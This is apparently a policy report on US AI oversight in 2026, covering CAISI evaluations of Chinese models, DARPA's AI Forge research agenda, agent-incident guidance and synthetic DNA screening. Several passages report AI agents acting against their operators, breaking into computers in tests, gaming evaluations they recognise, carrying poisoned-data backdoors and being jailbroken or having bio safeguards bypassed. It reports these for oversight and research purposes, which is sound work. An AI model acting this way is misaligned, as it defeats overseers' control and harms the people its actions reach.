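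The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models in mathematics and science, where DeepSeek had reported good results. It fell far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, for which DeepSeek had reported no results. CAISI kept the PortBench tasks secret, and only a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so developers could hardly have trained their models on them. That makes both tests better evidence of general ability than well-known public ones. But V4 Pro also did poorly on the hacking benchmark, which is public, so exposure to the questions cannot fully explain the gap. The model may also have been worse at long tasks.

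Either side could have picked tests to suit its case. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, which is the right safeguard, but outsiders have to take its word for it. They also cannot examine PortBench, which CAISI promised to describe in detail but still listed as non-public in July. The hacking score is less reliable because CAISI estimated it from part of the benchmark. Even so, the ranking does not depend on one test, and V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on all three of the harder benchmarks.

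The cost comparison favoured DeepSeek this time. To compare V4 Pro with the American model that was most competitive on price, CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It would probably have looked far cheaper against GPT-5.5. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failures.

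The strongest rival on price is still a fair comparison for a buyer. The report is also good evidence that CAISI's staff were not working towards a predetermined conclusion, since they published a result that undercut a boast their secretary had made seven months earlier.

### Other published evaluations

In December 2025, between the two DeepSeek reports, CAISI published a short evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The model was much more censored in Chinese, agreeing with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Few people were using the model, which was downloaded a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1 was in its first month.

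The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 was more worrying. CAISI rated the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and level in hacking with Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The dates imply a gap of roughly six months overall and four in hacking, compared with eight months for V4 Pro. The two overall figures come from different sets of tests, though, because the July set had no abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

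GLM-5.2's safety results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it withstood CAISI's own automated attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

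In that last comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards and the Chinese models without any, because a model that a user downloads and runs at home does not automatically come with them. The results accurately reflect how people use each product, but they do not show that Chinese developers train their models to refuse less, since part of the difference may come from the safeguards around the American models.

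Later in July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached 17 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which the institutes took as a sign that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in. Kimi K3 did not refuse any of this work.

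They also listed the limits of the test. The simulated network had no defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a route deliberately left open for the attacker. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about half of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating is uncertain because it rests on that one benchmark.

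UK AISI, CAISI's British counterpart, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and also found it the strongest open-weight model for hacking and similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. This makes a simple error in CAISI's set-up less likely, but the two institutes work closely together, so it is weaker evidence than tests by an unconnected group would be.

### Testing with American developers

CAISI and UK AISI have also helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix vulnerabilities in their products. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaboration as voluntary. In one case, the testers reported two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's agents that could have let a skilled attacker act as the user on other websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, according to the news site CyberScoop.

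This is the clearest public example of a government test showing a company something it had missed. It is also a favourable sample, because the companies chose to describe the work, and a developer has less reason to publicise a warning it ignored.

The centre is known to have published full evaluations of only two American models, both during the Biden administration. It tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute before the companies released them. The results came out on 19 November and 18 December 2024, according to UK AISI.

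### More than 40 evaluations, few reports

On 5 May 2026, NIST put the centre's total at more than 40 evaluations. By then the centre had published five known reports on specific models: the two from 2024 and one each on DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each report counts as one evaluation, the public had seen at most about one in eight.

The true share made public may be lower. NIST gave the total right after describing its agreements with developers and referred to "such evaluations", which may mean it counted only tests under those agreements. In that case, the three reports on Chinese models do not belong in the count, and the public had seen two of more than 40 evaluations. NIST has not explained how it counts, so a quick retest of an updated model might count the same as a study lasting weeks.

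Every evaluation the centre is known to have published since it was renamed in June 2025 has been of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. This follows from the Action Plan, which called for publishing research on Chinese models, and from the agreements, under which companies hand over confidential products. It also suits a department that promotes American technology. CAISI's reports show that Kimi K3 helps with hacking, but they don't show whether an American model failed a test shortly before its launch.

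### The halt in publication

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed his order on reviewing powerful models, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. According to the Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, CAISI continued testing and coordinating with other agencies internally, but people familiar with the matter thought the halt put the centre's future at risk. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston responded that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI agenda, but gave no reason for the halt.

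The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the larger role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. CAISI's focus on China, which makes its published work lopsided, thus gave it a defender in the president's party.

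CAISI published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments after the instruction. Officials may have lifted the halt temporarily or made an exception for Chinese models, but they have not said which. No later evaluation of a particular model is known. In late November, CAISI's online news section still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment.

Democrats took up the matter in August. On the 4th, Mark Warner of Virginia and four other senators asked the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). On the 13th Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked for answers to four questions by 1 September:

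1. What justified the White House's removal of two directors, the withdrawal of CAISI's announcement of testing agreements and the block on its reports?
2. How did the department respond to the weaknesses in Kimi K3, and how would it prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks of powerful Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
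4. Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The first question assumes a disputed point, since the Commerce Department maintains that the second director, Chris Fall, resigned. The last question has a firmer factual basis, because CAISI published censorship scores in September and December 2025 but none in its three 2026 reports. The first of those reports came out a month before the June instruction, so the halt cannot be the only reason the scores are missing.

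Lutnick is not known to have replied publicly. In November the Associated Press reported that Congress had begun in August to ask about the missing reports, but it did not mention any answer.

The centre still publishes work on methods, although the Associated Press described it as having stopped publishing research. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and invited comments until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, also published a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 leading models on 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. The models were right about half the time, and they usually answered even when they recognised that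 a question could have a dangerous use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### What outsiders cannot judge

Because of the halt and the earlier silence on American models, nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether a test has ever delayed a release, how often a developer launched a model despite a poor result, or whether officials listened to CAISI when they decided how to treat a particular model. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a critical article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argued that American vetting of models has little influence on outcomes. The public evidence is consistent with that, but it would also be consistent with CAISI quietly persuading companies to fix serious problems.

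The new cyber tests may be harder still to judge, because the June order classifies the benchmarking done under the NSA. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that the public will have no way to learn where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently.

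CAISI has good reasons to withhold part of this work. A detailed account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would be dangerous, and companies might stop sharing unreleased models if their weaknesses became public before they could fix them. But neither reason justifies withholding everything. In its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI published scores, comparisons and the limits of its tests without explaining how to carry out an attack. It could publish the same information about an American model after release, as the institute did for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

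## Research on interpretability and control, and guidance for incidents

CAISI's tests measure what a model does in situations that testers have thought of. They give little insight into why it behaves that way or what it would do in untested situations. The AI Action Plan proposed research on these harder questions. The White House argued in the plan that developers understand in outline how large language models work but often cannot explain a particular output, which makes any one system hard to predict. Officials saw this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". People who worry about AI escaping human control would want the same research.

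The plan names three fields. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, later defined them in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026):

- *Interpretability* makes the behaviour, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people.
- *Control* covers techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent.
- *Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it.

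This definition of control is broader than the one AI safety researchers often use, which covers safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its operators. DARPA's research agenda also includes that case.

### AI Forge

The plan's first recommendation in this area was a research programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities. This became AI Forge. In January 2026 its organisers met eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on a list of problems. DARPA published the list in June and asked universities what they could contribute. Each university could send one reply, due by 22 June, according to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026). Nearly 130 responses came in, according to DARPA's *AI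 Forge* page.

The list has 15 problems, five in each field. On interpretability, DARPA says many current methods find only correlations. They can show that some feature of the input mattered, but not which mechanism inside the model caused the decision or how the model will behave under stress. Existing methods also depend on experts studying one model at a time. Automating the work is risky because software can produce fluent explanations that do not match what the model did, which may lead operators to trust the model too much.

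DARPA's research problems on control start from two ways a model can fail to do what people meant. Its training may have rewarded something other than what its designers wanted, or it may have learned a skill that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. DARPA also wants secure ways to contain AI agents, on the assumption that an agent may not be trustworthy, and better stress tests, because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and game the result.

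One robustness problem is poisoned training data. A few manipulated files in an enormous collection can give a model a flaw that appears only in particular circumstances. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee clean data at internet scale, so it is asking for ways to limit the damage.

The list also mentions tests for deception and for goals that drift. Much of it could have come from a safety laboratory, although the Commerce Department had taken "safety" out of CAISI's name a year earlier. The military purpose is clearer in a problem about systems that keep learning while in use. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of such systems outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make them secure, whereas a safety researcher might first ask whether anyone should deploy them.

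Universities compete for the money in rounds, and each may submit one proposal per round, on one problem. A governing council picks teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses which of them receive a 12-month award. Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the paperwork and contracts. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that a project's total budget in the first round could not exceed $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Teams estimate their computing needs separately. Only universities and military academies can apply, which excludes the national laboratories and lets companies take part only as partners of a university. The one-proposal limit gives more universities a chance, but a university with several strong groups has to choose between them.

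The programme's organisers had moved quickly by late 2026, but there was no sign yet that research had begun. On 26 August GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round had closed by the next day, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. By 25 November the organisers had published a second set of nine problems and added a fourth field, AI assurance, which concerns how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. One of the new problems is how to control AI that carries out research and development by itself. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* showed no awards at that date and still listed a schedule as due on 23 October. Because each project lasts a year, the first full results are unlikely before autumn 2027.

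AI Forge counts as an added measure because it has a funded competition, but it is small so far. It is unclear how many projects the agencies can pay for. Twenty projects funded at the limit would cost $30 million. For comparison, NSF is investing $380 million in a national network of automated laboratories, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), and NSF (2026) announced $100 million for regional hubs that give scientists computing power for AI.

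In February 2026 DARPA also invited proposals for CLARA, a programme separate from AI Forge that aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, a branch of AI that derives conclusions by logical proof. Companies usually add the reasoning to a finished language model, and DARPA officials think the resulting systems lack real safeguards, according to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026). CLARA would join the two from the start, so that engineers could check more of a system's behaviour by proof.

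### The research strategy and the hackathon

The second recommendation was to give the three fields priority in a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP, the White House science office, was to write. The first sign of that priority was a memo for the 2027 fiscal year, dated 23 September 2025, from Russell Vought, the White House budget director, and Kratsios. McKenzie (2025) reported its release in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027*. In the memo, the White House (2025) told agencies to emphasise interpretability, steerability and adversarial robustness, and named better methods for evaluating AI as a further priority, but gave no funding amounts for any of them.

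The fields appeared again in an August 2026 national security technology strategy. OSTP included "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security" among 12 branches of AI that the country should lead in, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). More detailed strategies for each technology were to follow. It is unclear whether the research plan promised in 2025 will still be published separately.

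The third recommendation was a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security weaknesses. The defence, energy and homeland security departments, CAISI and NSF were to coordinate it, but the plan gave none of them the lead. It is unclear whether they have held the hackathon.

### Evaluation research

The Action Plan also contains a group of items on evaluation. They are more than a research programme, because the White House wrote that regulators should over time explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. That is a modest opening for regulation in a plan that set out to remove it. The items had made uneven progress by late 2026:

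| Recommendation | Responsible | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines so that agencies can run their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | A CAISI partnership with the General Services Administration on evaluating AI, from March 2026 |
| Support for the science of measuring AI | NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and others | A place in the 2027 research priorities; CAISI's work on methods |
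| Meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year | CAISI | Unclear |
| Secure sites for trying out AI systems in realistic conditions | Energy Department and NSF | NSF money for sites in farming, transport, disaster response and other fields |
| A consortium to develop measurement methods | Commerce Department | The NIST AI Consortium, under its new name since May 2026 |

In March, CAISI also agreed to joint research with OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI without exposing confidential data (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). This work could matter a good deal for safety, because companies often cite confidentiality as a reason to keep outsiders away from their models.

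Better methods help only if agencies use the results, and the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's evaluations when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. The center also cited a Government Accountability Office finding that four agencies, including CAISI's partner the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

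By the Wilson Center's count, on 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public administrative step for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Most of the evidence was guidance, requests for information and calls for proposals, which an agency can issue by itself. AI Forge followed the same pattern, as its organisers had produced two lists of problems and a competition before any visible research.

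### The budget request

The president's budget request for 2027 does not match the research priorities his advisers had set for the same year. He asked Congress to cut NSF from $8.8 billion to $4 billion and raise defence spending by 44%, to almost $1.5 trillion, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. DARPA's money for AI Forge may be safe because DARPA belongs to the Defense Department, although the overall increase does not show that DARPA's research would get more. NSF's part is more exposed. The foundation pays for much of the basic computer science, and many of the doctoral students, that AI Forge's university teams would draw on, and a handful of one-year projects could not make up for losing more than half its budget.

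Congress may not agree to the cut. It largely preserved the 2026 research budgets that Trump had wanted to reduce, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* (2026). The third partner, CAISI, can contribute expertise to AI Forge but little money, since its small budget must also pay for its testing.

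### Guidance for incidents

The Action Plan also prepared for AI systems that fail or come under attack. It called on NIST to work with industry so that incident response teams include AI in their standards and methods. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, was to add AI to the playbooks that agencies follow after a cyberattack. Security officials were to consult CAISI and their agency's chief AI officer. The defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies were to encourage sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems.

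On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, according to the National Law Review (2026). The agencies define these as incidents in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits or oversight set by their operator, so the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target.

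This guidance goes further than the plan did. In July 2025 officials wrote mostly about AI that breaks down or that an attacker exploits, and Lutnick had recently told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. By October 2026 AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, so the danger of AI acting against its operator's wishes was much easier to demonstrate. Those breaches probably contributed more to the guidance than the plan did.

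### Why the research met little opposition

Most disputes over AI policy are about who may stop or delay a product. Research grants give nobody that power and don't require companies to file reports or wait for approval, so accelerationists who object to almost any rule for developers had little reason to object to AI Forge. Companies also stand to gain from it, because DARPA invites them to use the universities' "brainpower" on shared problems and expects teams to publish their results under open-source licences that let anyone build on them.

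People who want stronger safeguards also supported the research. Nonnecke, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, put the investment in interpretability, control and robustness first among the plan's strengths and called the opacity of current models a serious national security risk. The two sides could agree because supporters of stronger safeguards expected the research to improve oversight, while the other side expected it to speed adoption.

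Low priority may be another reason. When Kratsios described the plan to the House science committee in January 2026, he summarised it as three aims: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. Understanding the models was not among them. A programme that costs little and binds nobody draws little opposition, but it may also lack defenders when budgets are tight.

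### What research can do for safety

The argument for public funding is that companies neglect some of this research. DARPA argues that industry underfunds problems specific to national security because they bring no immediate commercial return. DARPA's argument is more convincing for military needs than for interpretability in general, because several AI companies have their own teams working on it. But university researchers can publish interpretability findings that a company might prefer to keep private, and open licences would let every developer use a good method, including the Chinese companies whose models CAISI found easier to misuse.

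Limited access to models may restrict what the universities can find. Researchers need a model's weights to trace the cause of a decision inside it, and the leading American companies keep theirs private. AI Forge promises access to frontier models, but its first round offers computing and models through the cloud, and teams are to estimate the credits they need. If that means ordinary customer access, they will be able to study the most capable closed models only from outside and will have to look for mechanisms in weaker open ones. Methods that work on the open models may fail on the more capable closed ones.

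Research findings also don't oblige anyone to act on them. If a team found a reliable way to detect that a model was deceiving its operators, no federal rule would require a developer to run the check before a release or to hold back a model that failed it. CAISI could add the check to its own tests, but companies take part in those voluntarily too.

Success in this research could increase some risks. DARPA hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, and its report describes military systems that act too fast for traditional human oversight. A commander who trusts a more predictable system is likely to give it more to do. If the system's failure rate per decision falls to a tenth but it makes a hundred times as many decisions, there will be ten times as many failures.

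## Biosecurity and the screening of synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening addresses the risk that someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon. It happens outside the model, when a design becomes physical material. The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. The second Trump administration kept the idea but left the rule in doubt for 18 months. In November 2026 it issued a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027.

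### Why DNA orders are a control point

A language model can explain a laboratory technique, and a specialised biological model can propose a new genetic sequence. Someone must still turn an AI-designed sequence into physical DNA and test it to find out whether it works, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Laboratories often order DNA online from specialist companies, which can review an order before making the DNA.

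Biosecurity worries about synthetic DNA predate today's AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and companies began to write screening software a few years later. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 as voluntary "best practice", according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many large suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol.

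Screening has three steps:

1. *The sequence.* Software compares the order with the genes of dangerous organisms and toxins. Under the 2024 framework it did so in windows of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. If the closest match belonged to a federally regulated agent, the supplier had to treat it as a sequence of concern, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.
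2. *The customer.* The supplier checks the buyer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, the purpose of the order. Federal guidance also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such material changes hands, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office.
3. *The review.* A match does not show bad intent, since vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences. Staff examine the flagged order, and if they cannot resolve their doubts they report it to the authorities.

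### How AI weakens list matching

Screening DNA orders against a list works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one already on it. AI design tools can propose proteins that differ from known ones but might function the same way, and NIST has warned that current screening tools could fail to detect the sequences for them.

In a study published in Science in October 2025, some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past DNA suppliers' screening software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared. The study is therefore evidence that screening needs constant maintenance, not that it has failed.

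It is uncertain how much AI adds to the danger today. AI-generated designs may not work, and laboratory skill is still a barrier. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND analysed transcripts from a 2025 experiment in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models, and found that the models often gave wrong advice. But models have improved since then, and in August 2026 Science published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses, all of which infect bacteria.

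If models become reliable guides, screening DNA orders will matter more, because expert knowledge will be easier to obtain than the DNA itself. Screening software will have to predict what a sequence might do, as well as check what it resembles.

### The 2024 framework and the order of May 2025

The 2024 framework was to take effect in two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers had to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, the threshold would have fallen to 50 nucleotides. Suppliers would also have had to look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a listed organism, and for short pieces that a buyer could join into something dangerous, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

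The framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. In *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, for example, Eurofins Genomics "self-attests" that it complies. Rutgers University told its scientists that the head of each research project and anyone who had a synthesis machine were responsible for following the framework.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August, and to add ways of enforcing it. The order was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding.

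OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime it was hard to tell which rules applied, and a university lawyer could reasonably have advised either compliance or waiting. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treated the 2024 framework as still in place until OSTP replaced it. *A risk-based framework* described the first stage only as "planned to take effect" and the rules overall as "in flux". The health department's preparedness office posted a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework.

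The White House finished another part of the order first, publishing a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. The policy restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" work, meaning experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research were too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy covers plans to make or modify a dangerous computer-designed agent. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building biological design software, unless an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved.

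### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The fullest public account is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The main changes are these:

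| Subject | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with screening software that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop machines | Makers vet buyers; sequence screening planned from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited offline use |
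| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and verified screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Timing | April 2025 and October 2026 | In phases, in full by October 2027 |

NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test suppliers by posing as an adversary. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

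A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities have good reason to check what their laboratories buy, since one careless purchase could lose them grants.

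Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder but thought some of its key wording was vague. He also worried that a buyer could order short pieces from several suppliers and stay below the 50-nucleotide threshold.

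### The Action Plan's three biosecurity items

The Action Plan of July 2025 came out eleven days before OSTP's deadline and repeated much of the May order. Its first biosecurity item was to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary attestation. The November policy adopts this requirement on paper, but only for recipients of federal life sciences funding. Depending on how agencies define life sciences, it could leave out engineering or computer science groups that order DNA.

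The plan also told OSTP to bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, by Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, explains that the purpose is to catch split orders, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence among companies so that none of them sees the whole. Hopkins proposed that NIST appoint an outside body to collect suppliers' reports in a database. Suppliers would not be able to look up one another's customers, which would protect privacy and trade secrets. Hopkins thought the proposal would probably need money from Congress.

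There is no public sign that OSTP has created such a mechanism, so the data-sharing item, the one aimed most directly at the weakness Esvelt described, counts as announced but not carried out. The reporting rules in the November policy may help, because the FBI could connect suspicious orders reported by different companies. But suppliers report only orders that have been flagged, and the pieces of a well-divided order might not be flagged.

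The remaining item was for CAISI, security agencies and research institutions to build and update evaluations of AI models for national security risks. CAISI tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but has published little about the results. Hopkins urged CAISI to concentrate on pandemic risks, because dozens of costly tests for lesser harms would be hard to sustain.

Hopkins also wanted CAISI to test some biology-only models. A chatbot mainly increases the number of people who could make a known pathogen, whereas a biological model might help an expert make a worse one. The largest biological model when Hopkins wrote was Evo 2, released in February 2025, which took 2.25 × 10^24 computing operations to train. That was more than 20 times the reporting threshold for biological models in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked a month before Evo 2's release. All of CAISI's published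 reports on particular models concern general-purpose ones.

### Who is covered and who is not

By one estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. This gives Washington considerable leverage over suppliers, which would lose most of their market if they did not qualify. But leverage through funding does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about 25% of American human-pathogen research is done without federal money.

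The quarter the policy doesn't cover may carry more than a quarter of the risk. A university scientist with a federal grant has a career to lose and a biosafety officer on campus, while someone planning an attack can avoid federal money. The policy will stop such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers. The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but provided no means of making this happen. NTI reads the text as allowing, but not requiring, a company that sells to both federally funded and other customers to screen everyone.

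Companies that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than companies that do, a problem the policy's preamble acknowledges. Certification may even help a determined buyer find them, because federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers qualify, and anyone who knows that can work out which do not. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. One is to keep bad actors from easily identifying suppliers that might let an order through, and another is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. The first goal matters less as screening becomes closer to universal.

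Foreign suppliers are a larger gap. Researchers know of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, but only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. A foreign company that wants federally funded American customers will presumably need certification. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that access to the American market could therefore spread screening abroad without a treaty. But companies that do not sell to the United States would not have this incentive. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have started their own efforts.

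The November policy is stronger on benchtop synthesisers than the 2024 framework, because new machines will have to refuse unauthorised jobs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that this requirement applies only to new machines, according to 王. The policy encourages but does not oblige manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. Gronvall added that people can also alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

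Developers of AI models are mostly outside the policy too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the companies that build biological design tools. Some AI companies have their own safeguards, but in September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its biological protections. It did not allege that they meant harm.

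States have done little to fill the gaps. The requirements in California's gene synthesis law apply only to the California State University, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, so the law covers fewer buyers than the federal rule.

### Bills to make screening mandatory

Closing the private gap would take an act of Congress. Members from both parties have backed two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them into a law with these terms:

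- Every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines would have to screen orders and check customers, whether or not the buyer had federal money.
- The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years.
- NIST would have authority to test screening software, including against sequences designed by AI.

These are NTI's terms for a combined bill, and neither existing bill necessarily contains all of them. The current Congress is about to end, so NTI is aiming for a law early in the next one. Among other Senate bills on related problems, S. 3952 would have NIST develop evaluation tools and would guard against the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons, and S. 4363 deals with the risks of engineered biology in the national biodefence assessment.

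Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. In an open letter of June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies in asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter's title also includes record-keeping. FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a think tank that helped organise the letter. The version in the biotechnology magazine GEN, *Open Letter* (2026), also lists national security experts and former White House officials among the supporters.

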